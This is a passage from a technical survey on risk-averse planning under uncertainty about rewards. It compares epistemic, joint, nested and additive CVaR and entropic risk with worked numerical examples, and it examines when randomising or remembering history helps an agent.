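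Epistemic CVaR is also concave in the occupancy u, because it is the minimum of many linear functions of u, one for each way the adversary can weight the hypotheses. This concavity will matter for randomising, but it is not why memory is unnecessary.

Static CVaR of the return is different, because two policies with the same occupancy can have different return distributions. For example, an agent might first receive a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability and then reach the same state either way. There it can choose a certain reward of 10 or a gamble that gives 0 or 24 with equal probability. There is no discounting, and the tail fraction is 0.5.

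| Policy in the second state | Possible returns | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 10 | 10, 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Always gamble | 0, 20, 24, 44 | 22 | 10 |
| Gamble half the time, ignoring the past | 0, 10, 20, 24, 30, 44 | 21 | 10 |
| Gamble only after receiving 0 | 0, 24, 30 | 21 | 12 |

The last two policies have the same occupancy, so their expected returns are equal under any reward function, but only the one with memory reaches a CVaR of 12. Its worst half of episodes are exactly those that began with 0. CVaR averages over those episodes, so the gamble, with a mean of 12, is better there than the sure 10. After a 20, gambling could bring the total down to 20, which would put that episode in the worst half. Every memoryless policy has a CVaR of 10, however often it gambles.

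Maximising CVaR does not always require a policy with memory. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a stationary randomised policy is as good as any policy with memory when CVaR is applied to the rewards an agent receives at individual steps in the long run, rather than to their total. This is because how often the agent takes each action in each state determines the long-run distribution of single rewards, but these frequencies do not determine the distribution of the total.

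The argument for memoryless policies also fails when the transitions are uncertain, even under a purely epistemic objective, because the same policy has a different occupancy under each model and the transitions the agent sees are evidence about which model is true. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this issue by requiring a stationary policy fixed at the start. They note that finding the best deterministic policy for a finite list of models is still NP-hard, even when the objective is only the average across the models. When the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, BROIL's linear program solves the corresponding problem for randomised policies in polynomial time.

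### When randomising helps

An agent with epistemic risk aversion can gain a lot by flipping a coin between two policies, whereas a risk-neutral agent gains nothing, because the average of the two policies' expected returns cannot exceed the larger one. Suppose that action X returns 10 if H1 is true and 0 if H2 is true, while action Y returns 0 under H1 and 10 under H2. The hypotheses are equally likely, and the tail fraction is 0.5.

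| Choice | Expected return under H1 | Expected return under H2 | Epistemic CVaR | Joint CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The coin makes the expected return 5 under both hypotheses, so neither is worse than the other. The actual return is still 10 or 0 with equal probability, as it is for X or Y alone, so joint CVaR does not change.

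Both results are cases of general inequalities. Let m be the policy that follows π₁ with probability k and π₂ otherwise. For epistemic CVaR, the adversary chooses weights q on the hypotheses, under the same caps as before, and

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CVaR}_a(J(m,R)) &= \min_q \big[k\,\mathbb{E}_q J(\pi_1,R) + (1-k)\,\mathbb{E}_q J(\pi_2,R)\big]\\
&\ge k\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a(J(\pi_1,R)) + (1-k)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a(J(\pi_2,R))
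\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because the same q applies to both policies when they are mixed, while the second line uses the worst q for each policy separately. Randomising between the policies can therefore do better than either one alone when they do badly under different hypotheses.

For joint CVaR, let S₁(σ) and S₂(σ) be the values that CVaR's threshold formula gives for the two policies at a threshold σ, before maximising over σ. The return of m comes from π₁ with probability k and from π₂ otherwise, so its expected shortfall is the weighted average of theirs, and

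$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CVaR}_a(G(m,R)) &= \max_\sigma \big[k\,S_1(\sigma) + (1-k)\,S_2(\sigma)\big]\\
&\le k\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a(G(\pi_1,R)) + (1-k)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a(G(\pi_2,R))
\end{aligned}$$

Under joint CVaR, a single σ has to serve both policies, which can lower the maximum but not raise it, so the coin is never better than the better of the two policies. The adversary can change only the probabilities of H1 and H2 under epistemic CVaR, but under joint CVaR it can also change the coin's probabilities. In the example, it doubles the probability that the coin picks the wrong action for the true hypothesis, which makes a return of 0 certain.

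The second proof also works for aleatoric CVaR if a single reward function replaces R. It covers agents that randomise at every step, because they could make all their random choices before the episode and then follow the resulting deterministic policy. That policy may need memory, as in the gamble example.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, studied when random decisions reduce risk. If the distribution is known, deterministic decisions are optimal for a class of risk measures called mixture-quasiconcave. Some measures that combine the mean with a deviation from it fall outside this class, so an agent using them can benefit from randomising even when all its risk is aleatoric. If the distribution is itself uncertain, they show that for any ambiguity-averse measure satisfying a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which randomising is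 strictly better.

The benefit of randomizing can be small in applications. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) compares deterministic and random plans for disrupting an opponent's network. When the distribution is known, deterministic plans are optimal for CVaR. Random plans gain an advantage as uncertainty about the distribution increases, and this advantage averages 4.67% at the highest level tested. Random plans also did better on new data, but that comparison included only problems where their advantage was already at least 1%.

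Regret gives another reason to randomise. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) considers a planner who chooses between two actions and wants to minimise the largest possible regret, measured against the best action for the true state of the world. Let M_X be the most that X can beat Y by, and M_Y the most that Y can beat X by. The planner should choose Y with probability

$$\frac{M_Y}{M_X + M_Y}$$

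This probability is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever each action could be the better one. For X and Y above, the planner chooses each action with probability 1/2, which reduces the maximum regret from 10 to 5. If Y paid 30 under H2, the planner would choose Y with probability 3/4 and have a maximum regret of 7.5.

### Raiffa's coin and the reply to it

Howard Raiffa used the same hedge in 1961 against Ellsberg's urns. A person who prefers the urn with known proportions could instead flip a coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whatever colour the ball is, the bet wins with probability one half, the same as in the known urn. Raiffa concluded that the preference for the known urn has no good basis. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) strengthens the argument by putting only 49 winning balls among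 the 100 in the known urn. Betting by coin flip then wins with probability 50%, compared with 49% for the known urn, whatever the unknown urn contains.

The reply is that the coin gives no protection once it has landed. Someone who has flipped heads holds an ordinary bet on red from an urn of unknown composition, which is the bet they wanted to avoid. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that Raiffa computes the chances for each colour of ball, but could just as naturally compute them for each side of the coin. Saito also objects that Ellsberg's subjects could not choose both the urn and the colour, and that a person may not stick to the result of the flip. Kuzmics and colleagues describe how an ambiguity-averse person could want to flip again after every flip, and might end up betting on the known urn anyway.

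Saito models the disagreement with a parameter δ, the person's degree of belief that randomising removes the uncertainty. The value of randomising is δ times the value computed Raiffa's way plus 1 − δ times the value computed after the coin has landed. For a person who judges each option by its worst hypothesis, a coin flip between X and Y is worth 5δ. Epistemic CVaR corresponds to δ = 1.

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that early randomising can even make things worse. They imagine someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and flips a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on. Choosing by coin makes both temperatures matter to the person, and the bet is just as ambiguous after the flip. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, take a middle position. They prove that people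 whose later choices follow their earlier plans are indifferent to a coin flipped before the uncertainty resolves, but can strictly prefer some coins flipped afterwards.

Kuzmics and colleagues used videos to present both arguments to experimental subjects. The first was that a bet decided by a coin flip wins half the time, whichever colour of ball is drawn. The second was that once the coin has landed, nobody can state the chance of winning. Some groups could choose a coin bet, which the experimenters carried out after drawing the balls, so these subjects could not flip again.

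| Videos shown | Known urn, no coin bet offered | Known urn, coin bet offered | Coin bet, where offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| The reply | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The groups had only 44 to 60 members. The videos contained no new facts about the bets, yet they changed what people chose, which suggests that many subjects had not understood the problem. After both videos, far fewer people chose the known urn when the coin bet was available than when it was not. This fits ambiguity aversion, though Kuzmics and colleagues acknowledge that they decided to test that difference after seeing the data. Even with both arguments explained, 23% picked the 49% bet over a guaranteed 50% chance.

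For a reward function, the timing supports Raiffa's argument, because what people want is usually settled before the agent flips a coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* states that the hedge is complete only if the uncertainty counts as resolved before the coin toss. But the people affected by one episode still receive 10 or 0 rather than 5, so an owner who cares about that single outcome has no reason to give anything up to randomize.

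Over many episodes, randomizing can hedge against uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If the agent flips a new coin in each of 100 episodes, the total is about 500 under either hypothesis, with a standard deviation of 50. If it flips once and keeps the result, the total is 0 or 1,000. Joint CVaR of the total is about 460 for repeated flips and 0 for the single flip. Alternating between X and Y gives exactly 500, so a deterministic policy is still at least as good, as the inequality requires. Spreading actions across episodes protects the owners, whether or not the agent uses a coin to do it.

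### A wrong reward is wrong every time

The lottery and the shortcut from the earlier example have the same joint distribution in one episode, with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 18. Now suppose that the agent repeats its choice in n episodes, that luck is independent between them, and that the agent learns nothing about the reward in the meantime. The variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_1 + \cdots + G_n) = n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\,|\,R)\big] + n^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(J(\pi,R)\big)$$

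The first term is the variance due to luck, averaged over the hypotheses. The second comes from uncertainty about the reward, and it grows with n² because the same reward function applies in every episode.

| 100 episodes | Mean of the total | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1,400 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Shortcut | 1,400 | 1,800 | 18 |

The probability of doing worse than the safe action, which brings 1,000, falls from 10% for one lottery to about 2% for a hundred. For the shortcut, it stays at 10%. Most policies carry both kinds of risk, and a small reward error can eventually account for most of the variance. An error that accounts for 1% of the variance in a single episode accounts for about half of it over 100 episodes.

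Meraklı and Küçükyavuz use this to justify an objective that ignores random variation in costs. They plan stocks of relief supplies for slow disasters such as droughts, and they argue that adding up costs over many kinds of item evens out this variation and leaves parameter uncertainty as the main source of risk. The argument holds only if the items share the same parameter errors, because independent errors would even out too.

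Repeating a bet increases some of its risks. *Risk and Uncertainty*, an essay on a "fallacy of large numbers", observes that the maximum possible loss grows in proportion to the number of bets. A hundred lotteries could lose 4,000, although the chance of this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone who could not survive any loss would refuse the series, however long. The lottery's total also becomes more variable in absolute terms, even as its average per episode becomes more predictable.

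The same formula applies to n copies of a policy that run side by side. If a hundred robots each take the lottery, their good and bad luck tends to average out. But if they share the same wrong reward function, they all make the same mistake, and adding more copies does not reduce that risk. Giving the copies different policies can reduce it. If half the robots follow X and half follow Y, the owners get an average of 5 per robot whichever hypothesis is true.

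### When data arrive

If the agent instead sees the true reward after its first episode, it can try the shortcut once, then continue if H1 is true or switch to the lottery if H2 is true. Its expected total is then 2,000 under H1 and −40 + 99 × 14 = 1,346 under H2. At a tail fraction of 0.1, a hundred lotteries still have the higher epistemic CVaR, but the comparison is now 1,400 to 1,346 instead of 1,400 to −4,000. At any tail fraction above about 0.11, the agent tries the shortcut, whereas without feedback it would refuse at every tail fraction below 1.

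Late feedback is worth less because each additional episode before it arrives lowers the total reward by 54 if H2 is true. Running copies in parallel can remove most of the benefit of feedback. If a hundred robots all try the shortcut on the first day, they lose 4,000 in total under H2 before any of them learns anything, whereas one robot sent ahead would lose 40.

Learning also changes the form of the best policy. The agent's actions now depend on the rewards it has seen, so it has to remember them, and it visits different states under H1 than under H2. A single occupancy no longer describes its behavior, so the proof that a memoryless policy suffices fails. For unknown transitions, Rigter and colleagues provide the memory by including the whole history in the state, since the history and the prior together determine the agent's current beliefs. This makes the number of reachable states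 grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Remembering the history doesn't help an agent that sees only its proxy reward.

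## Should the risk measure be applied once to everything or in two layers?

An episode may go badly for a robot's owners because the robot was unlucky or because it pursued the wrong reward. An agent that guards against both has to combine the two risks into one score. Researchers have combined them in several ways, and these methods can lead to opposite choices even at the same tail fraction.

### The joint, nested and additive forms

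The joint form takes one CVaR over every combination of hypothesis and luck:

$$\text{Joint} = \mathrm{CVaR}_a\big(G(\pi,R)\big)$$

The nested form takes a CVaR within each hypothesis i and a second one across the results:

$$C_i = \mathrm{CVaR}_{a_1}\big(G(\pi,r_i)\big), \qquad \text{Nested} = \mathrm{CVaR}_{a_2}(C)$$

The fraction a₁ sets the agent's caution about luck, and a₂ sets its caution about the hypotheses.

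The additive form starts from the mean and subtracts a separate penalty for each kind of risk:

$$\text{Additive} = \mathbb{E}[J] - w_1\big(\mathbb{E}[J] - \mathbb{E}[C]\big) - w_2\big(\mathbb{E}[J] - \mathrm{CVaR}_{a_2}(J)\big)$$

E[C] is the average of C_i over the posterior. The w₁ penalty is for risk from luck, and the w₂ penalty is for uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Other versions use variances as penalties.

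The names are not standard. Eriksson and colleagues call the nested form "composite risk", and *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) also has "composite" in its title. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses "nested" for dynamic risk.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 10 and an action that pays 20, but has a 0.1 chance of paying −40 instead if H2 is true. H2 has probability 0.1. The scores below use 0.1 for every tail fraction.

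| Form | Score of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.4 | gamble |
| Joint | 14 | gamble |
| Nested | −40 | sure 10 |
| Additive, both weights 1 | 8.6 | sure 10 |
| Additive, both weights 0.5 | 14 | gamble |

The overall chance of losing 40 is 1%, so the worst tenth of all cases consists of the 1% that return −40 and another 9% that return 20, for an average of 14. Under H2, the worst tenth of episodes all return −40. H2 alone makes up the worst tenth of the hypotheses, so the nested score is −40. The additive agent subtracts 5.4 for luck and another 5.4 for the hypotheses, but it doesn't account for the bad luck occurring only under H2.

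Two layers of caution can be less strict than one. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and every tail fraction is 0.5. Under H1 an action returns −100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and under H2 it always returns −30. The worst half of episodes under H1 averages −20, so H2 is the worse hypothesis and the nested score is −30. The worst half of all cases, pooled across both hypotheses, consists of the 5% at −100 and another 45% at −30, so the joint score is −37. If the alternative is a sure loss of 33, the joint agent accepts that loss and the nested agent chooses the risky action.

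### One budget or two

The adversary from the dual form of CVaR explains both results. In the joint form it has a single budget of 1/a. The earlier formula for reward hypotheses adapts Proposition 1 of Rigter and colleagues, which covers an agent that knows the reward but has only a prior over transition functions P:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(G) = \min_{\delta,\,\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\xi}[G], \qquad 0 \le \delta(P)\;\xi_P(s_0,b_0,s_1)\cdots\xi_P(s_{H-1},b_{H-1},s_H) \le \frac{1}{a}$$

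The factor δ(P) makes a transition function more or less likely, and the factors ξ change the probabilities of the transitions within it. The product of these factors is bounded for every transition function and every history of H steps. With a tail fraction of 0.1, the product can be at most 10, so an adversary that makes a bad transition function five times as likely can at most double the probability of a bad run of events under it.

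The proposition needs a small correction. Rigter and colleagues write each ξ as a function of only the state, action and next state, but the last step of their proof requires it to depend on the history too. For example, suppose a machine has a 0.5 chance of breaking on each of two days, unless it has already broken, and a breakdown gives a reward of −10. There is only one transition function, so δ is 1. At a tail fraction of 0.8, the CVaR is −9.375, because breakdowns make up 75 of the worst 80 percentage points. An adversary that must use the same factor on both days can't go above 1.25 without exceeding the cap on the first day, so it can lower the expected return only to −8.59. With a factor of 1.25 on the first day and 1.67 on the second, it reaches −9.375. The result is correct if the factors can vary with the history, as they can in the game that the paper then builds.

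The nested adversary can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by up to 1/a₂ and, separately, the probability of an outcome within that hypothesis by up to 1/a₁. In the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 40, the joint adversary can raise that chance at most tenfold, to 10%, whether it increases the probability of H2 or of the bad outcome within H2. The nested adversary can increase both tenfold, which makes the loss certain.

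In the gamble with a joint value of −37 and a nested value of −30, the joint adversary can do more damage because its cap of 2 applies to the product of its factors for hypothesis and luck. It multiplies the probability of H1 by δ = 0.2, which lets it multiply the chance of disaster within H1 by 10, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. Disaster is then certain under H1. The adversary multiplies the probability of H2 by 1.8, so the new probabilities are 0.1 for −100 and 0.9 for −30. A nested adversary can't do this because its factor for luck may never exceed 2, however unlikely it makes the hypothesis, so it can raise the chance of disaster under H1 only from 0.1 to 0.2.

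### What always holds

Two inequalities follow from this. The simpler one compares the joint score with the average of the CVaRs within each hypothesis, at the same tail fraction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_a(G\,|\,R)\big] \ \ge\ \mathrm{CVaR}_a(G)$$

The proof uses the worst factors for luck under each hypothesis and leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged. No factor exceeds 1/a, and the new probabilities add up to 1, so the joint adversary could have chosen these factors. Its minimum is therefore at least as low as the value they give.

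For the nested score, the joint tail fraction has to be the product of the two fractions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{a_2}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{a_1}(G\,|\,R)\big) \ \ge\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{a_1 a_2}(G)$$

The nested adversary can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/a₂ and the probability of an outcome within it by at most 1/a₁. The product is at most 1/(a₁a₂), so a joint adversary with that limit could make the same changes, and nested CVaR is never below joint CVaR at fraction a₁a₂. Setting a₂ = 1 gives the inequality for the average. Setting a₁ = 1 shows that epistemic CVaR is never below joint CVaR at the same fraction.

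The gamble with the 1% loss meets the bound exactly, since its nested score with both fractions at 0.1 and its joint score at 0.01 are both −40. For a₁ and a₂ between 0.1 and 1, the nested score is 20 − 0.6/(a₁a₂), which equals the joint score, 20 − 0.6/a, when a = a₁a₂. The joint agent therefore prefers the sure 10 when a is below 0.06, and the nested agent prefers it when a₁a₂ is below 0.06, for example with 0.24 in each layer.

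A designer who uses a familiar tail fraction such as 0.05 in both layers may therefore get a much more cautious agent than they expect. Suppose luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 under every hypothesis, and the expected return is normally distributed across hypotheses with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The average of the worst 5% of a normal distribution lies 2.06 standard deviations below its mean. The nested form adds the standard deviations to get 7, so the score is −14.4. The joint form adds the variances to get 25, so the standard deviation is 5 and the score is −10.3. A joint agent would need a tail fraction of about 0.005 to be as cautious as the nested one.

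### SENTINEL's composite risk

SENTINEL, the ensemble method by Eriksson and colleagues, uses the nested form with any pair of risk measures:

$$F^C = \rho_E\big(\rho_A(Z\,|\,\theta)\big)$$

Here Z is the return, θ is a model of the environment, ρ_A covers luck under that model, and ρ_E covers uncertainty about the model. The paper writes each measure as an average under distorted probabilities. For CVaR, it gives the distortion

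$$U_\alpha(t) = \min\Big(\frac{t}{1-\alpha},\,1\Big)$$

and applies it to the probability that Z exceeds each value.

This does not match the paper's own definition of CVaR, which is the mean of the lowest returns. The distortion gives the mean of the highest values. That is the bad tail when Z is a loss, but the good tail when Z is a return. For a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, the best fifth averages 20 and the worst fifth averages −10. SENTINEL picks the action with the highest score, so an agent that followed the printed distortion literally would seek risk. The paper's experiments report the mean of the worst 25% of returns, which indicates that the authors meant the lower tail. For returns, the distortion with tail fraction a should be

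$$U(t) = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{1-t}{a}\Big)$$

Eriksson and colleagues also use α inconsistently. They write that CVaR reduces to the mean at α = 1, which is true of their definition, but their distortion gives the mean at α = 0. To average over the worst quarter of outcomes, α must be 0.25 in the definition and 0.75 in the distortion.

The theorems still hold after these corrections. Theorem 2 is that the composition of ρ_A and ρ_E is coherent if both measures are. Coherence is a set of conditions that many researchers expect of a sensible risk measure. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, its score must be at least as high. Adding a sure amount to the outcome must add the same amount to the score, and doubling every outcome must double the score. For returns, the score of two combined positions must also be at least the sum of their separate scores, so the measure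 never penalizes diversification. (The paper states this condition for losses, which reverses the inequality.) The proof checks that each condition holds for the inner layer and then that the outer layer preserves it.

Nested CVaR and joint CVaR are both coherent, so coherence gives no reason to prefer the nested version. It does count against variance, as Eriksson and colleagues point out about earlier methods that penalise a weighted sum of variances. They list standard deviation among the coherent measures, but it fails their axioms because adding 5 to every return leaves it unchanged. Their theorem therefore does not cover the combinations they test that include standard deviation.

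According to Theorem 3, additive risk is the special case of composite risk in which a plain average replaces ρ_E, and composite risk is at least as large as additive risk. In terms of returns, this inequality means that the nested score is at most E[C], which is true because the CVaR across hypotheses can't exceed their mean.

Theorem 3 applies only to an unusual kind of sum. The paper defines aleatory risk as the average risk within the models minus the risk of the averaged model. The proof requires the other term to be the risk of the averaged model, which then cancels and leaves E[C], so the sum does not penalise disagreement between hypotheses. The additive form defined above does penalise it, through CVaR(J), and the theorem does not cover that form. In the example with equally likely hypotheses, the additive score with both weights at 1 is −35, below the nested score of −30.

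Eriksson and colleagues also compare the measures on simulated returns from mixtures of 100 normal distributions. They find that E[C] always understates the risk in the pooled data, and the first inequality above guarantees that it can't overstate it. They also find that composite risk comes closer, especially for small tail fractions. This is a weak argument for two layers, because the target in this test is the joint CVaR, which can be computed directly from the pooled returns.

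### Where the additive form goes wrong

The additive score with both weights at 1 equals the nested score when luck has the same spread under every hypothesis, as in the normal example. In that case G equals J plus independent noise, so the CVaR within a hypothesis is J plus a constant. The scores differ when both the average outcome and the spread depend on the hypothesis.

Weights that sum to more than 1 can lead to absurd choices. Suppose that H1 and H2 are equally likely and somebody offers the agent a free ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.5 if H1 is true and nothing otherwise. With tail fractions of 0.5, E[C] and CVaR(J) are both 0, while the mean is 25. With both weights at 1, the score is 25 − 25 − 25 = −25, and a larger prize would lower it further. Refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses a ticket that cannot make it worse off.

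Weights that sum to at most 1 prevent this, because the score is then a weighted average of E[J], E[C] and CVaR(J), none of which falls when an outcome improves. But each of the three is at least as high as joint CVaR at the same tail fraction, so their average is too. An additive agent with these weights is therefore never more cautious than a joint agent with the same tail fraction.

### Entropic risk

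For entropic risk with a single coefficient, the joint and nested forms are the same. Apply the measure within each hypothesis and then across them:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta\big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G\,|\,R)\big) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,\beta\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}|R]}\Big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G)$$

The outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm and leaves an average of averages. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) call this the tower property and note that VaR and CVaR lack it. RASR combines risk aversion about luck with "soft-robust" caution about the model, using the same coefficient for both.

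With different coefficients, the two forms separate. Let β₁ apply to luck and β₂ to the hypotheses:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta_2}\big(\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta_1}(G\,|\,R)\big) = \frac{1}{\beta_2}\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta_1 G}\,|\,R\big]^{\beta_2/\beta_1}\Big]$$

The lottery, whose risk is luck, and the shortcut, whose risk is the reward hypothesis, show the effect. The safe action still scores 10.

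| β₁ (luck) | β₂ (hypotheses) | Lottery | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.01 | 12.1 | 12.1 | lottery or shortcut |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | −1.4 | −1.4 | safe action |
| −0.01 | −0.05 | 12.1 | −1.4 | lottery |
| −0.05 | −0.01 | −1.4 | 12.1 | shortcut |

A score with two coefficients always lies between the joint scores for β₁ and β₂, because a more negative coefficient can only lower the result of either layer. Two moderate layers therefore can't multiply into an extreme one, as they can with CVaR. When both coefficients are close to zero, the score is approximately

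$$\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta_1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\,|\,R)\big] + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(J)$$

This is the weighted sum of variances that Eriksson and colleagues criticise, so the sum approximates a nested measure when risks are small. In the smooth ambiguity model, the agent is averse to ambiguity only if β₂ is more negative than β₁. If the coefficients are equal, the agent is neutral to ambiguity, however risk-averse it is.

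The tower property also makes planning easier. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that entropic risk obeys a Bellman equation, and that some policy is optimal for the whole problem and for every part of it. Discounting complicates this, because entropic risk depends on the scale of the returns. The same β makes an agent far more cautious if the designer counts rewards in cents instead of dollars. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so Hau and colleagues multiply β by γᵗ too. With γ = 0.9, β falls by more than half in seven steps. The optimal policy needs no randomness or memory of past states, but it does depend on the time step.

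They also prove that if a new transition model is drawn independently at every step, their problem reduces to one with a single transition model, the posterior mean. They chose this assumption because it makes the problem easier to optimise, and they leave fixed models to later work. The same assumption would be dangerous for an uncertain reward. Suppose an agent with β = −0.01 takes the shortcut 100 times. If the reward hypothesis is redrawn at random each time, the score is 1,210, which beats the 1,000 from the safe action, but if one hypothesis is true throughout, the score is −3,770. Even with redrawing, the mean reward function would not be enough, because rewards appear inside the exponential, whereas transition probabilities enter the calculation linearly and can be averaged. The agent would have to value each shortcut at its entropic score of 12.1 instead of its mean of 14.

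Benyamine and colleagues show that treating the two layers differently can rule out ordinary dynamic programming. Their objective averages over luck and applies a risk measure only across models, which for entropic risk means β₁ = 0. Under their assumptions, a law-invariant measure across models permits ordinary dynamic programming only if it amounts to the worst case, the best case or the mean, which excludes entropic risk and CVaR. They suggest adding variables to the state, improving the policy by gradient descent, or giving up law-invariance. Their result is about uncertain transitions, so it does not affect BROIL's linear program for uncertain rewards.

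### The case for each form

The joint form suits an owner who cares about one episode. Rigter and colleagues argue for it with a taxi example. A passenger who misses a flight loses the same amount whether the taxi's traffic model was wrong or the taxi met a run of red lights. The single tail fraction is also easy to interpret, as the share of all possible journeys that count as bad. Hau and colleagues also object to methods that are risk-averse about the model but risk-neutral about chance.

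The nested form suits owners who would accept one kind of risk but not the other. With a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.1, the lottery scores 12.5 and the shortcut −40, so the agent prefers the lottery to a sure 10 and refuses the shortcut. No joint CVaR can rank them this way. It may also be right for different people to set the two levels. Rigter describes an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few, and suggests letting patients choose based on their own outlook on the risks. A hospital could let a patient set a₁ but choose a₂ itself to account for errors in its model of the disease. Rigter considers it natural to be neutral about luck when a policy runs many times, which corresponds to a₁ = 1.

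Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, give another reason for separate levels. They argue that caution about ignorance should decrease as the agent collects data, so that the agent isn't too conservative. Their opening example is a pole-balancing task in which an agent that varied its tail fraction during training did better than agents with fixed fractions. But that agent applied CVaR to its return distribution, so the example is about caution over luck. Even with a fixed a₂, the penalty for uncertainty about the hypotheses shrinks as the posterior narrows. In the normal example, this penalty is 8.3, and it halves when the hypotheses' standard deviation halves.

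The worst-case rule of Löhr and colleagues is also nested. In their driving test, an agent that applied CVaR to a single estimated model took the dangerous short route while it had few observations of the hazard. If three crossings produce no crash, the estimated crash probability is zero, and CVaR cannot raise it. The test shows that an agent using CVaR must also represent its ignorance, but it doesn't show that two layers are better than one. After the same three crossings, a joint agent with a uniform prior would estimate a crash probability of 0.2, and at a tail fraction of 0.1 it would treat the crash as certain.

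The additive form is the easiest to inspect because a designer can see how much each kind of risk lowers a policy's score. It is a reasonable choice when chance makes outcomes vary about equally under every hypothesis and the weights sum to at most 1, but a poor one when the main danger is a hypothesis under which rare accidents become common.

The most serious objection to the nested form is that its score depends on how the designer divides uncertainty between luck and ignorance. For example, we can redescribe the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 40 by replacing H2 with two hypotheses, one with probability 0.01 under which the action always loses 40, and one with probability 0.09 under which it always pays 20. The distribution of outcomes in one episode is unchanged, so the joint score is still 14. But the nested score rises from −40 to 14, and the nested agent now takes the gamble.

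A defender of the nested form can reply that the two descriptions differ when the gamble is repeated, as the lottery and the shortcut did. Under the original H2, about ten of every hundred episodes lose 40 and the others gain 20, for an average total of 1,400. Under the new description, there is a 1% chance that all hundred episodes lose, for a total of −4,000. But for a single episode, a nested agent can refuse a gamble under one description and accept it under another, even when the owner faces the same chances in both.

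## Can a learner tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart?

In a worked example, the designer states which part of the spread is luck and which is ignorance, but a learning agent has to estimate both from the same data.

### The law of total variance

Most methods start from an identity in probability theory. For a policy with return G and an unknown reward function R,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\,|\,R)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\,|\,R]\big)$$

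These are the two terms from the formula for repeated episodes, with n = 1. The first is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. If the transition probabilities are also unknown, R stands for the reward function and transition model together.

Suppose that two hypotheses are equally likely, and that an action has two equally likely returns under each:

| Hypothesis | Possible returns | Mean | Variance |
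|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10, 30 | 20 | 100 |
| H2 | 4, 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Both pooled | 4, 10, 12, 30 | 14 | 94 |

The average variance within a hypothesis is 58. The two means each lie 6 away from the overall mean of 14, so their variance is 36, and the total variance is 58 + 36 = 94. The two parts always add up to the total because, under each hypothesis, the average squared distance from the overall mean equals that hypothesis's variance plus the squared distance between its own mean and the overall mean. Here that gives 100 + 36 = 136 for H1 and 16 + 36 = 52 for H2, which average to 94.

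### Bayesian neural networks

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied the law to Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), given the data, rather than the single set of weights in an ordinary network. The networks in this paper also take a random input, called a latent variable, which lets them reproduce complicated noise, such as outcomes that fall into two separate clusters.

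To split the variance, the program draws one set of weights and makes many predictions with it, using different random inputs. The variance of these predictions measures the noise under those weights. The program then repeats this with other sets of weights. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the mean predictions for each set estimates the epistemic part.

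Epistemic uncertainty here means uncertainty about the weights, to the extent that it changes the mean prediction. Eriksson and colleagues observe that the method measures risk in the reward at each step, not in the whole return. A computer can only approximate the distribution over weights, and Depeweg and colleagues found that the choice of approximation method changes how much of the uncertainty is attributed to noise and how much to ignorance.

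### Quantile networks

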